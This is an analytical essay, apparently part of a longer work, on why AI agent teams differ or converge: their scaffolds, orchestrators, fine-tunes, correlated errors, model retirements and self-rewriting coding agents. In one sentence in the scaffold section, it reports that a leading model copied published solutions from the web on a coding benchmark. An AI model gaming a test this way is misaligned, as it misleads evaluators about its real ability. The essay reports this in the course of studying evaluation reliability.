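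Most of these scaffolds are structured similarly. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and 68% of surveyed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The steps come from the company's existing procedures. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. An insurer with a different procedure would need different steps.

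Access to data probably differs most. About 90% of surveyed systems read from databases, and 69% retrieve confidential or sensitive information, while 35% retrieve lasting public data. Two claims teams that share a model, prompt and orchestrator would still work from different customer files. The connections are more uniform, since 20 of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools.

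### How a scaffold comes to depend on one model

Pan and colleagues report that scaffolds, prompts and tests come to fit the behaviour of one model, and that newer models can break a working system. The likely cause is ordinary debugging, in which a developer watches where the model goes wrong and adds instructions to the prompt to correct it. After months of this, the prompt is full of corrections for one model's mistakes, and the surrounding code is written for the form of answer that model usually gives. A newer model may follow an old correction too literally or lay out its answers differently, and the workflow then fails even though the new model is better at most things. Developers of a software-development assistant dealt with this by keeping old models running beside new ones, which is one reason a deployed system may contain several models.

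The value of a scaffold therefore depends on the model inside it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in each of four scaffolds, with agents handling retail customers' requests. One scaffold, which included worked examples, tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings of models are under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.85 on one set of tasks and 0.15 on another, though the lower score has a wide margin of error.

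A vendor that copies a successful team must copy both its scaffold and its model, which is possible only while the provider still offers that model. Providers withdraw models for all customers at once. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, every team whose scaffold was built around it had to adapt. A withdrawal can change which teams work best without making them identical, so a configuration's past success becomes a less reliable guide to how its copies will perform.

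### How much the orchestrator changes results

Differences between scaffolds matter for selection only if they affect how well teams do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this for the orchestrator in particular. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of grading. They kept the prompts and tools the same and changed only how the agents worked together:

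- A single agent did the whole task.
- Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator gave out work and checked what came back.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debated with one another.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

This gave 260 combinations, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. Average success rates on four of the benchmarks were as follows.

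| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | about 0.55 | 0.631 | 0.609 | 0.604 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | about 0.56 | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.621 |
| PlanCraft (planning in a video game) | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.282 | 0.332 | 0.346 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.511 |

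Every kind of team beat the single agent on financial analysis, the centralized team by 81%, but every kind did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on planning. Across all six benchmarks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast by how easily a task divides. An analyst's question splits into news, regulatory filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. Making an object in the planning game takes three steps that depend on each other: look up the recipe, place the materials, craft the object. Centralized teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages. Teams also didn't help when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because little was left to gain.

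Those comparisons are with a single agent, but selection between teams depends on the differences between teams. Leaving out independent agents, which never compare their answers, the best and worst orchestrators in the table differ by 2.7 percentage points on financial analysis, 4.3 on office tasks, 6.4 on planning and 1.7 on software repair. Each combination was tested on 20 software tasks, so one task changes its score by five points, and a 1.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. On web research, the decentralized team scored 0.347 and the centralized team 0.32, about the same as a single agent. The gap was larger on command-line work, where centralized teams scored 0.278 and independent agents 0.350.

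The best orchestrator also varied with the model. On financial analysis, centralized teams improved on a single agent by 70% with OpenAI's models, 128% with Anthropic's and 164% with Google's. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because OpenAI's single agents started from a higher score, 0.465 against 0.280 for the others. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the three families' centralized scores average 0.72, well above the 0.631 that Kim and colleagues give for centralized teams overall.

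Kim and colleagues could predict which arrangement would do best for 87% of held-out combinations, using the number of tools, the model's strength, the single agent's score and measures of how the agents coordinated. Their predictions of success rates were much weaker, explaining about 37% of the variance. Because the best arrangement depends on such conditions, no orchestrator is best everywhere. A vendor serving only financial analysts and one serving only planners would keep different configurations. Companies that do the same kind of work would tend towards the same configuration, which reduces variation among competing teams.

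The orchestrators differ more clearly in cost than in success. Even with the same maximum number of steps, teams used more tokens than single agents. Decentralized teams used about 3.6 times as many and hybrid teams about 6.2 times as many, for similar results on most tasks. A buyer who couldn't see a two-point difference in quality could easily notice a 70% higher bill. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for coding agents built on open-weight models, where changing the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

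### Teams that win by doing more work

A team's advantage over a single agent may come from running a model more often. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems for this problem. Many of them compared a team with one run of one agent, although the team might call the model ten times. It is fairer to run the single agent several times and take a majority vote. Teams beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their advantage when the single agent was also run repeatedly.

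In one of the audited studies, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, but a majority vote on the answers they gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The gain over a single run therefore came from combining several answers, and the debate reduced it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found something similar for questions that require several linked facts. With the same amount of reasoning text, single agents matched or beat teams in three model families.

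The earlier giraffe example applies here. A buyer might keep a debating team because it beats the old single agent, even though voting without debate would have done better. Selection would then favor configurations that use the model more, and debate could spread along with them.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if every agent receives the same information, exchanging messages cannot add information about the right answer, although it can still help a model make better use of what it has. Agents probably hold different evidence more often in companies than in benchmarks, since one agent may have access to sales records and another to contracts. However, holding different evidence does not guarantee that discussion will help. In a test that split the evidence among agents, debate beat a smaller pool of independent answers but still scored below random guessing among four options, so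 the test could not show that sharing evidence helped.

### Whether a customer could notice the difference

Differences are larger when researchers compare whole scaffolds, including tools and prompts, for the same model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzed public results on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems. Among models entered with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. The gap between models within one scaffold was about as large, at 12.0 points.

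Part of that is noise. Five combinations of scaffold and model appeared more than once, and their repeat scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. One combination solved 198 problems on one occasion and 314 on another, presumably because its developers had improved the scaffold in between. Contestants also choose scaffolds and models to fit each other and put in different amounts of effort, so the comparison does not isolate the scaffold's effect.

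The gap between scaffolds may be narrower for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of software problems depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The newer range covers only three scaffolds and mixes two models, so it is weak evidence of a trend. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a wider gap for Opus 4.5 alone on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Dan and colleagues have since repaired or removed 480 of that benchmark's 731 tasks. They also found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the web, so a scaffold that made browsing easier could have scored higher without being better at the work.

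Whether a customer would notice a gap between two teams depends on how many tasks it can grade. If the teams' true success rates are 50% and 55%, the difference between their observed rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of tasks each team handles. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 800 tasks per team. A 15-point gap needs about 90. In the retail test, changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks, while noise between single runs was about two tasks.

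An insurer may process 800 claims in a few days, but checking whether it handled them correctly is harder. In 15 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different users and compare the results. The insurance developers learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Selection among teams can still work when individual judgments are unreliable, if better teams are somewhat more likely to stay in use and there are many decisions to average over. With only a few teams and a few renewals a year, luck could easily outweigh a five-point advantage.

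### Different jobs and competing variants

The systems covered in the interviews do very different work. They include an insurance claims system, a voice service for cars, a tool for biomedical research and an agent that moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing engine. If an organization had several agents, Pan and colleagues picked ones with distinct uses. This suited their aim of describing practice broadly, but it means the study shows how much agent systems vary in general, not how much competing systems vary. No customer would replace a claims system with a biomedical tool, so selection cannot act on the differences between them.

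Some vendors create variants of one kind of team by adapting a product for each client. Fifteen of the 20 systems serve outside businesses, and several interviewees described this practice. The vendor of a communication service gives each deployment its own tools and local dialogue. Another vendor has a flexible orchestration layer and sometimes fine-tunes models for particular clients, and a third adjusts each client's configuration by hand in response to feedback. The variants differ in prompts, tools and sometimes weights, and the vendor could copy most of those differences exactly.

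The variants are adapted to their clients, however. Dialogue written for callers in one region may work badly in another, and tools that connect to one client's systems won't work with another's. If a vendor copied the best-performing variant to a new client, the copy might be much less successful. The original may also have done well because its client had clean records or easy customers. To separate the configuration's quality from the client's circumstances, the vendor would have to run two variants on the same client's work. Developers who use A/B tests already do this with successive versions of a single system.

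## Fine-tuned models built on the same few base models

The deepest change a vendor can make when adapting a team to a client is to the model's weights. Only six of the 20 systems in the interviews by Pan and colleagues used fine-tuned models. A fine-tune is still the closest thing an agent team has to a genetic difference, because it is part of the model and anyone who holds the weights can copy it exactly. Whether fine-tunes make teams differ depends on how much the extra training changes and on how alike the models were beforehand.

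### What the extra training does

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then trains it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. A customer's fine-tune is another round of training that starts from the resulting weights.

An insurer might fine-tune a model on 3,000 past claims, each paired with the decision letter an experienced clerk wrote. For each claim, the training program measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the clerk's letter, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the letter more probable. After a few passes through the examples, the model writes letters that resemble the clerk's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own letters, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make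 high-scoring letters more likely.

The program can adjust every weight, which is called full fine-tuning. Alternatively, it can leave the base weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. A common way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and for each matrix W that it modifies, LoRA learns two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

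W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If the thin matrices A and B are 16 numbers wide, they contain 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. The fine-tune is then a small file of changes to one particular base model and is useless without it.

A company that tunes an open model can keep all of these files, but one that uses a provider's tuning service uploads its examples and gets back the name of a model to call, while the provider keeps the weights.

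A fine-tuned model keeps whatever traits of its base model the training examples don't change. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested this for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. The researchers took models with different biases and tuned each pretrained model on the instruction data used for another. The resulting biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the data. Repeating the same tuning with a different random seed also shifted the biases somewhat, so two companies with the same base model and data would get slightly different models.

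### Tuning services that providers have withdrawn

OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning platform in steps. According to OpenAI's documentation, organizations that had never tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027, but their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base models.

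In an email to developers quoted by the software vendor Tessl, OpenAI said it was winding down fine-tuning because newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. OpenAI had previously recommended tuning for teaching a model an industry's terminology and style. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer points out that only GPT-4.1 variants accepted training on examples and only o4-mini accepted reinforcement learning. Customers therefore had to choose between tuning an older model and using a newer one without tuning.

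Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, kept fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini available longer for customers who started by 31 March 2026. It invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and retrain on Foundry. Companies can also tune open models such as Meta's Llama on their own machines, where no provider can end the service. But for OpenAI customers who don't move, future differences between teams will have to come from prompts, tools and memory.

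### How often different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the errors of different models are. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who compared orchestrators.) They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so they compared each pair only on questions that both models got wrong.

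On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly at random would pick the same wrong option 33% of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random guessing would give 12.7% and the actual average was 42.3%. Part of the excess may come from the questions, since test writers choose plausible wrong options and unrelated test-takers would tend to choose the same ones.

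Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on 13.5 points more of their errors than an average pair, whoever made them. Companies that try the strongest models and keep the best are therefore choosing among the models whose errors coincide most. Different suppliers may also sell nearly identical models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

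The researchers also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those were presumably weak applicants whom any competent judge would reject, so shared error presumably explains only part of the gap.

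*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two unrelated forecasters who gave every event a probability close to 50% would both be about 0.5 too low when an event happened and 0.5 too high when it didn't, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly.

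### Whether models write the same things

Exam questions have one right answer, which limits how much models can differ. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

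When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, scored 0.81, and both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" to describe the same iPhone case. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

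Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these results on some of the original data and on 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main objection is that a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to the 0.11 or so for answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some excess similarity remains.

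They also note that the figure of eight models would be one if each model's answers were completely separate from the others', and about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them. Eight is closer to complete separation. "Time is a river" appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' 750 metaphors about time, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and nobody has a good human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

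Newer models do not give more varied answers on this measure. The average similarity among one model's answers was 0.805 in the newer set, consistent with the earlier result.

### Why choosing different suppliers adds little variance

The variance between teams that each run a single model depends on how differently companies choose and on how far apart the models are. If every two models are equally far apart, then

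between-team variance = ½ × D × (1 − Σp²),

where D is the squared distance between two models' typical behaviour and p is the share of teams that use each model. The term in brackets is the chance that two teams picked at random run different models. Choosing different suppliers raises that chance, but similarity between suppliers lowers D. If D falls by half, the variance falls by half, even if every company has its own supplier.

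Schaeffer and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much variation lies within models and how much lies between them. They measured variation in embeddings of metaphors on twelve topics, giving all 15 models equal weight. The total was 0.341, with 0.191 within individual models and 0.150, or 44%, between them. The table applies the formula to markets with less even shares, using invented numbers for the shares.

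| Share of teams using each model | Chance that two teams use different models | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|
| 15 models, equal shares | 0.93 | 0.150 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.62 | 0.100 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.19 | 0.030 |

Variation within a model is mostly chance, since the same model gives different answers when asked the same question twice. A copied team inherits the model's tendencies but not its particular answers. For whole-team copying, the absolute variance between teams therefore matters more than its share of the total. Variance in metaphors matters only if customers keep or drop teams because of it.

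### Differences between families that persist

Some differences between model families are large enough for a customer to notice. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for one metaphor about time, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed several in 86% of its answers, while the five OpenAI models they tested never did. A company whose software expects a single answer would soon notice.

Families also differ in how much a team gains from extra members. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly failures on forecasting questions correlate between copies of one model. The average correlation was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. With correlation ρ, N forecasters are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies of Llama are equivalent to about 1.6 and ten copies of Mistral to about 1.2, a small difference. A market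 of ten cooperating copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Whether tuning and personas restore variety

Models fine-tuned from the same base could diverge from one another or change in similar ways. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared related models by their metadata and model cards (the descriptions developers publish with them). Related models resembled one another, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and a model fine-tuned from it.

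Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with siblings differing more from one another than from their parent. Suppose each fine-tune differs from its parent by a shift d that all its siblings share, plus an individual change with variance σ². The expected squared distance is d² + σ² between parent and offspring and 2σ² between siblings, so siblings are closer to one another only if σ² is smaller than d². Only the individual change makes fine-tunes differ from one another, so a fine-tune can be quite unlike its base and still add little variance between competing teams. However, descriptions are a crude guide to behaviour, and the collection includes hobby projects as well as models built for business.

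Fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour diverge from its base model's more than the training data would suggest. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026) compared base models with versions tuned to play characters. Each model answered a 44-item personality questionnaire, with five options per item, as each of 1,144 personas. Llama 3.1 8B used the equivalent of 3.36 options. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of it tuned on data about literary characters, used 1.36 and chose the middle option 83.7% of the time. On 131 moral scenarios, however, the tuned model used more options than the base model, 4.27 compared with 2.99.

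Xiao and colleagues conclude that tuning for personas narrows the simulated population. On the personality test, the share of the human range that answers covered fell from 0.47 to 0.16 for the Llama pair, and from 0.64 to 0.38 when developers tuned Qwen3-32B into HER-32B. Members of a team built on one such tuned model therefore resemble each other more and differ more from teams on the untuned base. Both changes raise the between-group share of variation, at least on this test.

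Adding personas to the prompt costs less than fine-tuning. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested personas on seven models from seven providers with 100 open-ended questions. A single sentence giving an occupation ("You are an elementary school teacher") produced most of the available gain in the variety of opinions. Adding age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and it reduced variety on three models. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) also finds that more varied sets of personas are associated with more varied answers.

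But the variety in these experiments is among agents that share a model. Personas make teams differ only when companies choose different personas. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same limit when they told every model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The total variation in answers rose by 30%, but by one measure the models didn't move further apart. By two other measures, the models' typical answers spread in about a quarter more directions.

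Yao also found that single calls, repeated self-questioning and group discussion produced largely different opinions from the same models. Companies may therefore get more variety between teams by organizing their agents differently than by all lengthening the same personas.

### When a provider retires a base model

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, and every fine-tune built on them will stop working the same day. The last date for new training on its self-serve platform is 6 January, so customers who lose a fine-tune can't rebuild it there on a newer base. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, so customers who follow the advice will also lose whatever differences came from having chosen different bases.

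Companies can sometimes delay this. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. On Foundry, Microsoft plans to run tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after training on that model ends. A company that tuned an open model can keep the old base for as long as it likes.

When a provider retires a base model, it switches off good and bad fine-tunes together, so retirement doesn't select among them. It affects selection between teams by reducing group heritability. While the base is available, a vendor that installs a tuned model for another customer makes an exact copy, so the heritability of the model's part of the configuration is 1. Once the base is gone, the vendor can pass on only the training data and the prompts. It can't reuse a LoRA file, because the file stores changes to the old model's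 weight matrices, which the new model doesn't have.

Suppose that all the teams in a market use one base and that their differences have two sources. Some come from what each company's data teaches any model, with variance T. The rest come from how that data happened to interact with the old base, with variance I. If every company retrains on the same new base, the first part survives and the second is drawn afresh. Heritability across the change is then

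T ÷ (T + I).

If T is 60% of the variance, heritability is 0.6 for that round, so selection on teams changes the average trait only 60% as much as it would with exact copies. Variation between teams could stay the same, since new interactions replace the old ones. Companies that don't retrain also lose T, except for what they can put in a prompt. Any change that the new base makes to all teams alike shifts the average without adding variation for selection to act on. This shift appears in the last term of the Price equation, the one for imperfect copying.

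Vendors can make exact copies of a team only until the provider shuts down its base model. OpenAI dates its GPT-4.1 version to April 2025, 21 months before the shutdown, and the older of the two GPT-4o versions will have lasted 29 months. A vendor that copies its best team every month therefore gets 20 to 30 rounds of copying on one base model, compared with one or two for a vendor that copies only when customers renew each year.

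## Coding agents that evolve in isolation or by sharing experience

When a provider retires a base model, a company loses the fine-tunes built on it but keeps its scaffold, which is ordinary code. People wrote most of the scaffolds that Pan and colleagues studied. In some research systems, a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold over dozens of rounds, and a program tests each new version and decides whether to build on it. Some of these systems isolate each lineage (an agent and its ancestors), and others let lineages learn from one another. Comparing the two kinds shows how sharing affects the differences between agents.

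### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for a real coding agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. They began with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model inside the agent stayed fixed and only the scaffold changed. Each round had four steps:

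1. The program chose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. OpenAI's o1 model read the parent's code and its log from a task it had failed, and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent wrote this improvement into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The program tested the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it did well. If the agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

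The chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

w = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 ÷ (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working offspring it already had. An agent that solved half its tasks and had no offspring got a weight of 0.5, which fell to 0.1 once it had four. An agent that solved 20% and had no offspring got about 0.05, so the program occasionally built on weak agents too.

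Each branch learned only from itself, because o1 received only the parent's log and the new agent inherited code from one parent. If one branch developed a better editing tool, the others had to develop it themselves.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a 50-task sample, on which the full system scored higher than on the whole benchmark.

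| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive helped because some low-scoring agents had high-scoring descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a program that always built on the best agent so far would have abandoned that line. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gaps in that column.

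The researchers set fixed rules for which agents become parents and which are kept, and the agents couldn't edit those rules. This was also true of the main experiments in *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor in which agents can rewrite the procedure that improves them.

### How Group-Evolving Agents choose parents

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, argue that isolation wastes much of the variety in an archive, because a useful tool found in one branch is lost if that branch dies out. Their system also keeps an archive, but chooses several parent agents at once and lets them learn from one another's records.

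To choose parents, the program first measures how unusual each agent is. It lists the agent's results on a set of test tasks, with 1 for each task solved and 0 for each failure. The distance between agents i and j, whose lists are z<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>j</sub>, is

d(i, j) = 1 − (z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>j</sub>) ÷ (|z<sub>i</sub>| |z<sub>j</sub>|).

The dot product z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>j</sub> counts the tasks that both agents solved, and |z| is the square root of the number of tasks one agent solved. If two agents each solve 30 tasks and have 24 of these in common, the distance is 1 − 24/30, or 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. Its score is

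score = α × √novelty,

and the agents with the highest scores become the parents.

Weng and colleagues take the square root of novelty so that it has only a mild influence, but quadrupling an agent's novelty still doubles its score. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one that solves 45% and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.18. An agent that solves exactly the same tasks as four others scores zero, however many it solves. The rule therefore helps keep copies of one winner from filling the archive. It always selects the top-ranked agents, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents partly at random.

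### How the parents share experience

The program then collects the patches (sets of code changes) that produced each parent's scaffold, the parent's attempted solution to a randomly chosen task it had failed, the log of that attempt, and the test result. It puts all the parents' records into one pool.

Each parent gets the whole pool. In a reflection step, o1 turns the pool into instructions for improving that parent's workflow, tools or prompts. The parent then writes a patch for its own scaffold, and the program applies the patch and tests the result. New agents that run and have basic coding ability join the archive.

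The experiments used groups of two, so each agent learned from its own records and those of one other agent. Two parents produced two new agents, each with one parent's code and ideas from both.

### How much of the improvement came from sharing

Weng and colleagues compared their system, in which agents share experience, with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one parent produced one new agent per round. On SWE-bench Verified, they ran the sharing system for 30 rounds and the isolated one for 60, so that each produced 60 agents. The best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 88.3% after 20 rounds with sharing and 68.3% after 40 rounds without. A SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either method, mostly for testing agents.

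The two SWE-bench scores probably come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The researchers tested agents on 10 and then 50 tasks, and the top two on all 500, so the isolated system's score may come from the smaller set. Choosing the best of many agents on a small set tends to overstate the winner's score. That would favor the isolated system, so sharing probably did help. But a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The Polyglot scores both match whole numbers out of 60, 53 and 41.

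A stronger model contributed to the rise from 20.0% to 71.0%, along with better scaffolds. In both systems the first 40 agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the last 20 used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Polyglot runs switched halfway. Both systems switched after the same number of agents, so the switch doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise in either system came from its scaffolds. The benchmark is also less trusted now. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, after finding that models had seen some of its problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

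Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, tested sharing using a single open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, throughout. Their system can edit an agent after comparing its record on a task with that of an agent from another lineage. Often one agent has solved the task and the other has failed. The failing agent then adapts the other's approach to its own code without copying files. The system can also compare one agent's records across several tasks, which involves no sharing between lineages.

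With 200 test runs each, this system scored 93.2% on a Polyglot sample and an earlier system without either comparison scored 77.9%. Without the comparison between lineages, this system's score fell to 74.6%. That is slightly below the earlier system's score even though the reduced version still had the other comparison, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The cost of the experiments also limited the number of independent runs. Still, the large drop supports the finding that lineages improve faster when they learn from each other.

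Neither result shows that evolution is the most efficient way to get a good scaffold. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites work in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

### How sharing affects the differences between lineages

Weng and colleagues traced nine important tools through both archives. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, and the best agent in the isolated system had five. The isolated system also discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. Sharing therefore brought more of these tools together in one agent but didn't increase the number discovered.

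They also counted how many earlier agents had contributed to the best ones.

| Agents considered | Contributing ancestors, isolated lineages | Contributing ancestors, shared experience |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 9 | 17 |
| Best three together | 13 | 17 |
| Best five together | 16 | 18 |

Weng and colleagues take the first row as evidence that sharing combines more discoveries. The other rows show that sharing also makes the best agents' ancestries more alike. The next four agents add seven ancestors that the best agent lacks when agents don't share, but only one when they do, so the five best agents in the sharing system draw on nearly the same history.

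The three best agents in the sharing system began with the same three patches, and the researchers attribute gains of 42 percentage points to those patches. The gains listed for the best agent add up to 60 points, more than its total rise of 51, so they are only approximate. Sharing does not explain all of this common history, because the best agents in an isolated system can also descend from one successful ancestor. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine run, many later improvements built on a single agent, number 24.

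The agents still differed in results. The top five sharing agents solved between 58.3% and 71.0% of tasks, while the isolated system's top five solved between 45.0% and 56.7%. Some of this spread is due to chance, and copies of an agent don't inherit differences due to chance.

Sharing also helped agents recover from faults. The researchers manually inserted a bug into a randomly chosen agent's code and paired that agent with a working one from its original parent group. In five trials, the faulty agents needed an average of 1.4 rounds to repair the bug, compared with 5 for agents working alone. The test's design favors sharing, because the partner's records show how a working version behaves. Sharing could also make agents more alike, because an agent that compares itself with a more successful partner may drop an unusual method along with a faulty one.

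### Whether evolved scaffolds help other models and tasks

Weng and colleagues put several GPT and Claude models into their best evolved scaffold, and every one did better than in the starting scaffold on both benchmarks. Human-built scaffolds can come to depend on one model, but these improvements weren't specific to one, possibly because the patches mostly changed tools and workflow.

The gains from an evolved scaffold can vary widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold and 59.5% in its best one, while o3-mini improved only from 23.0% to 33.0%. The best scaffold on Polyglot had evolved with o3-mini, and it raised the two Claude models' scores by barely more than one percentage point.

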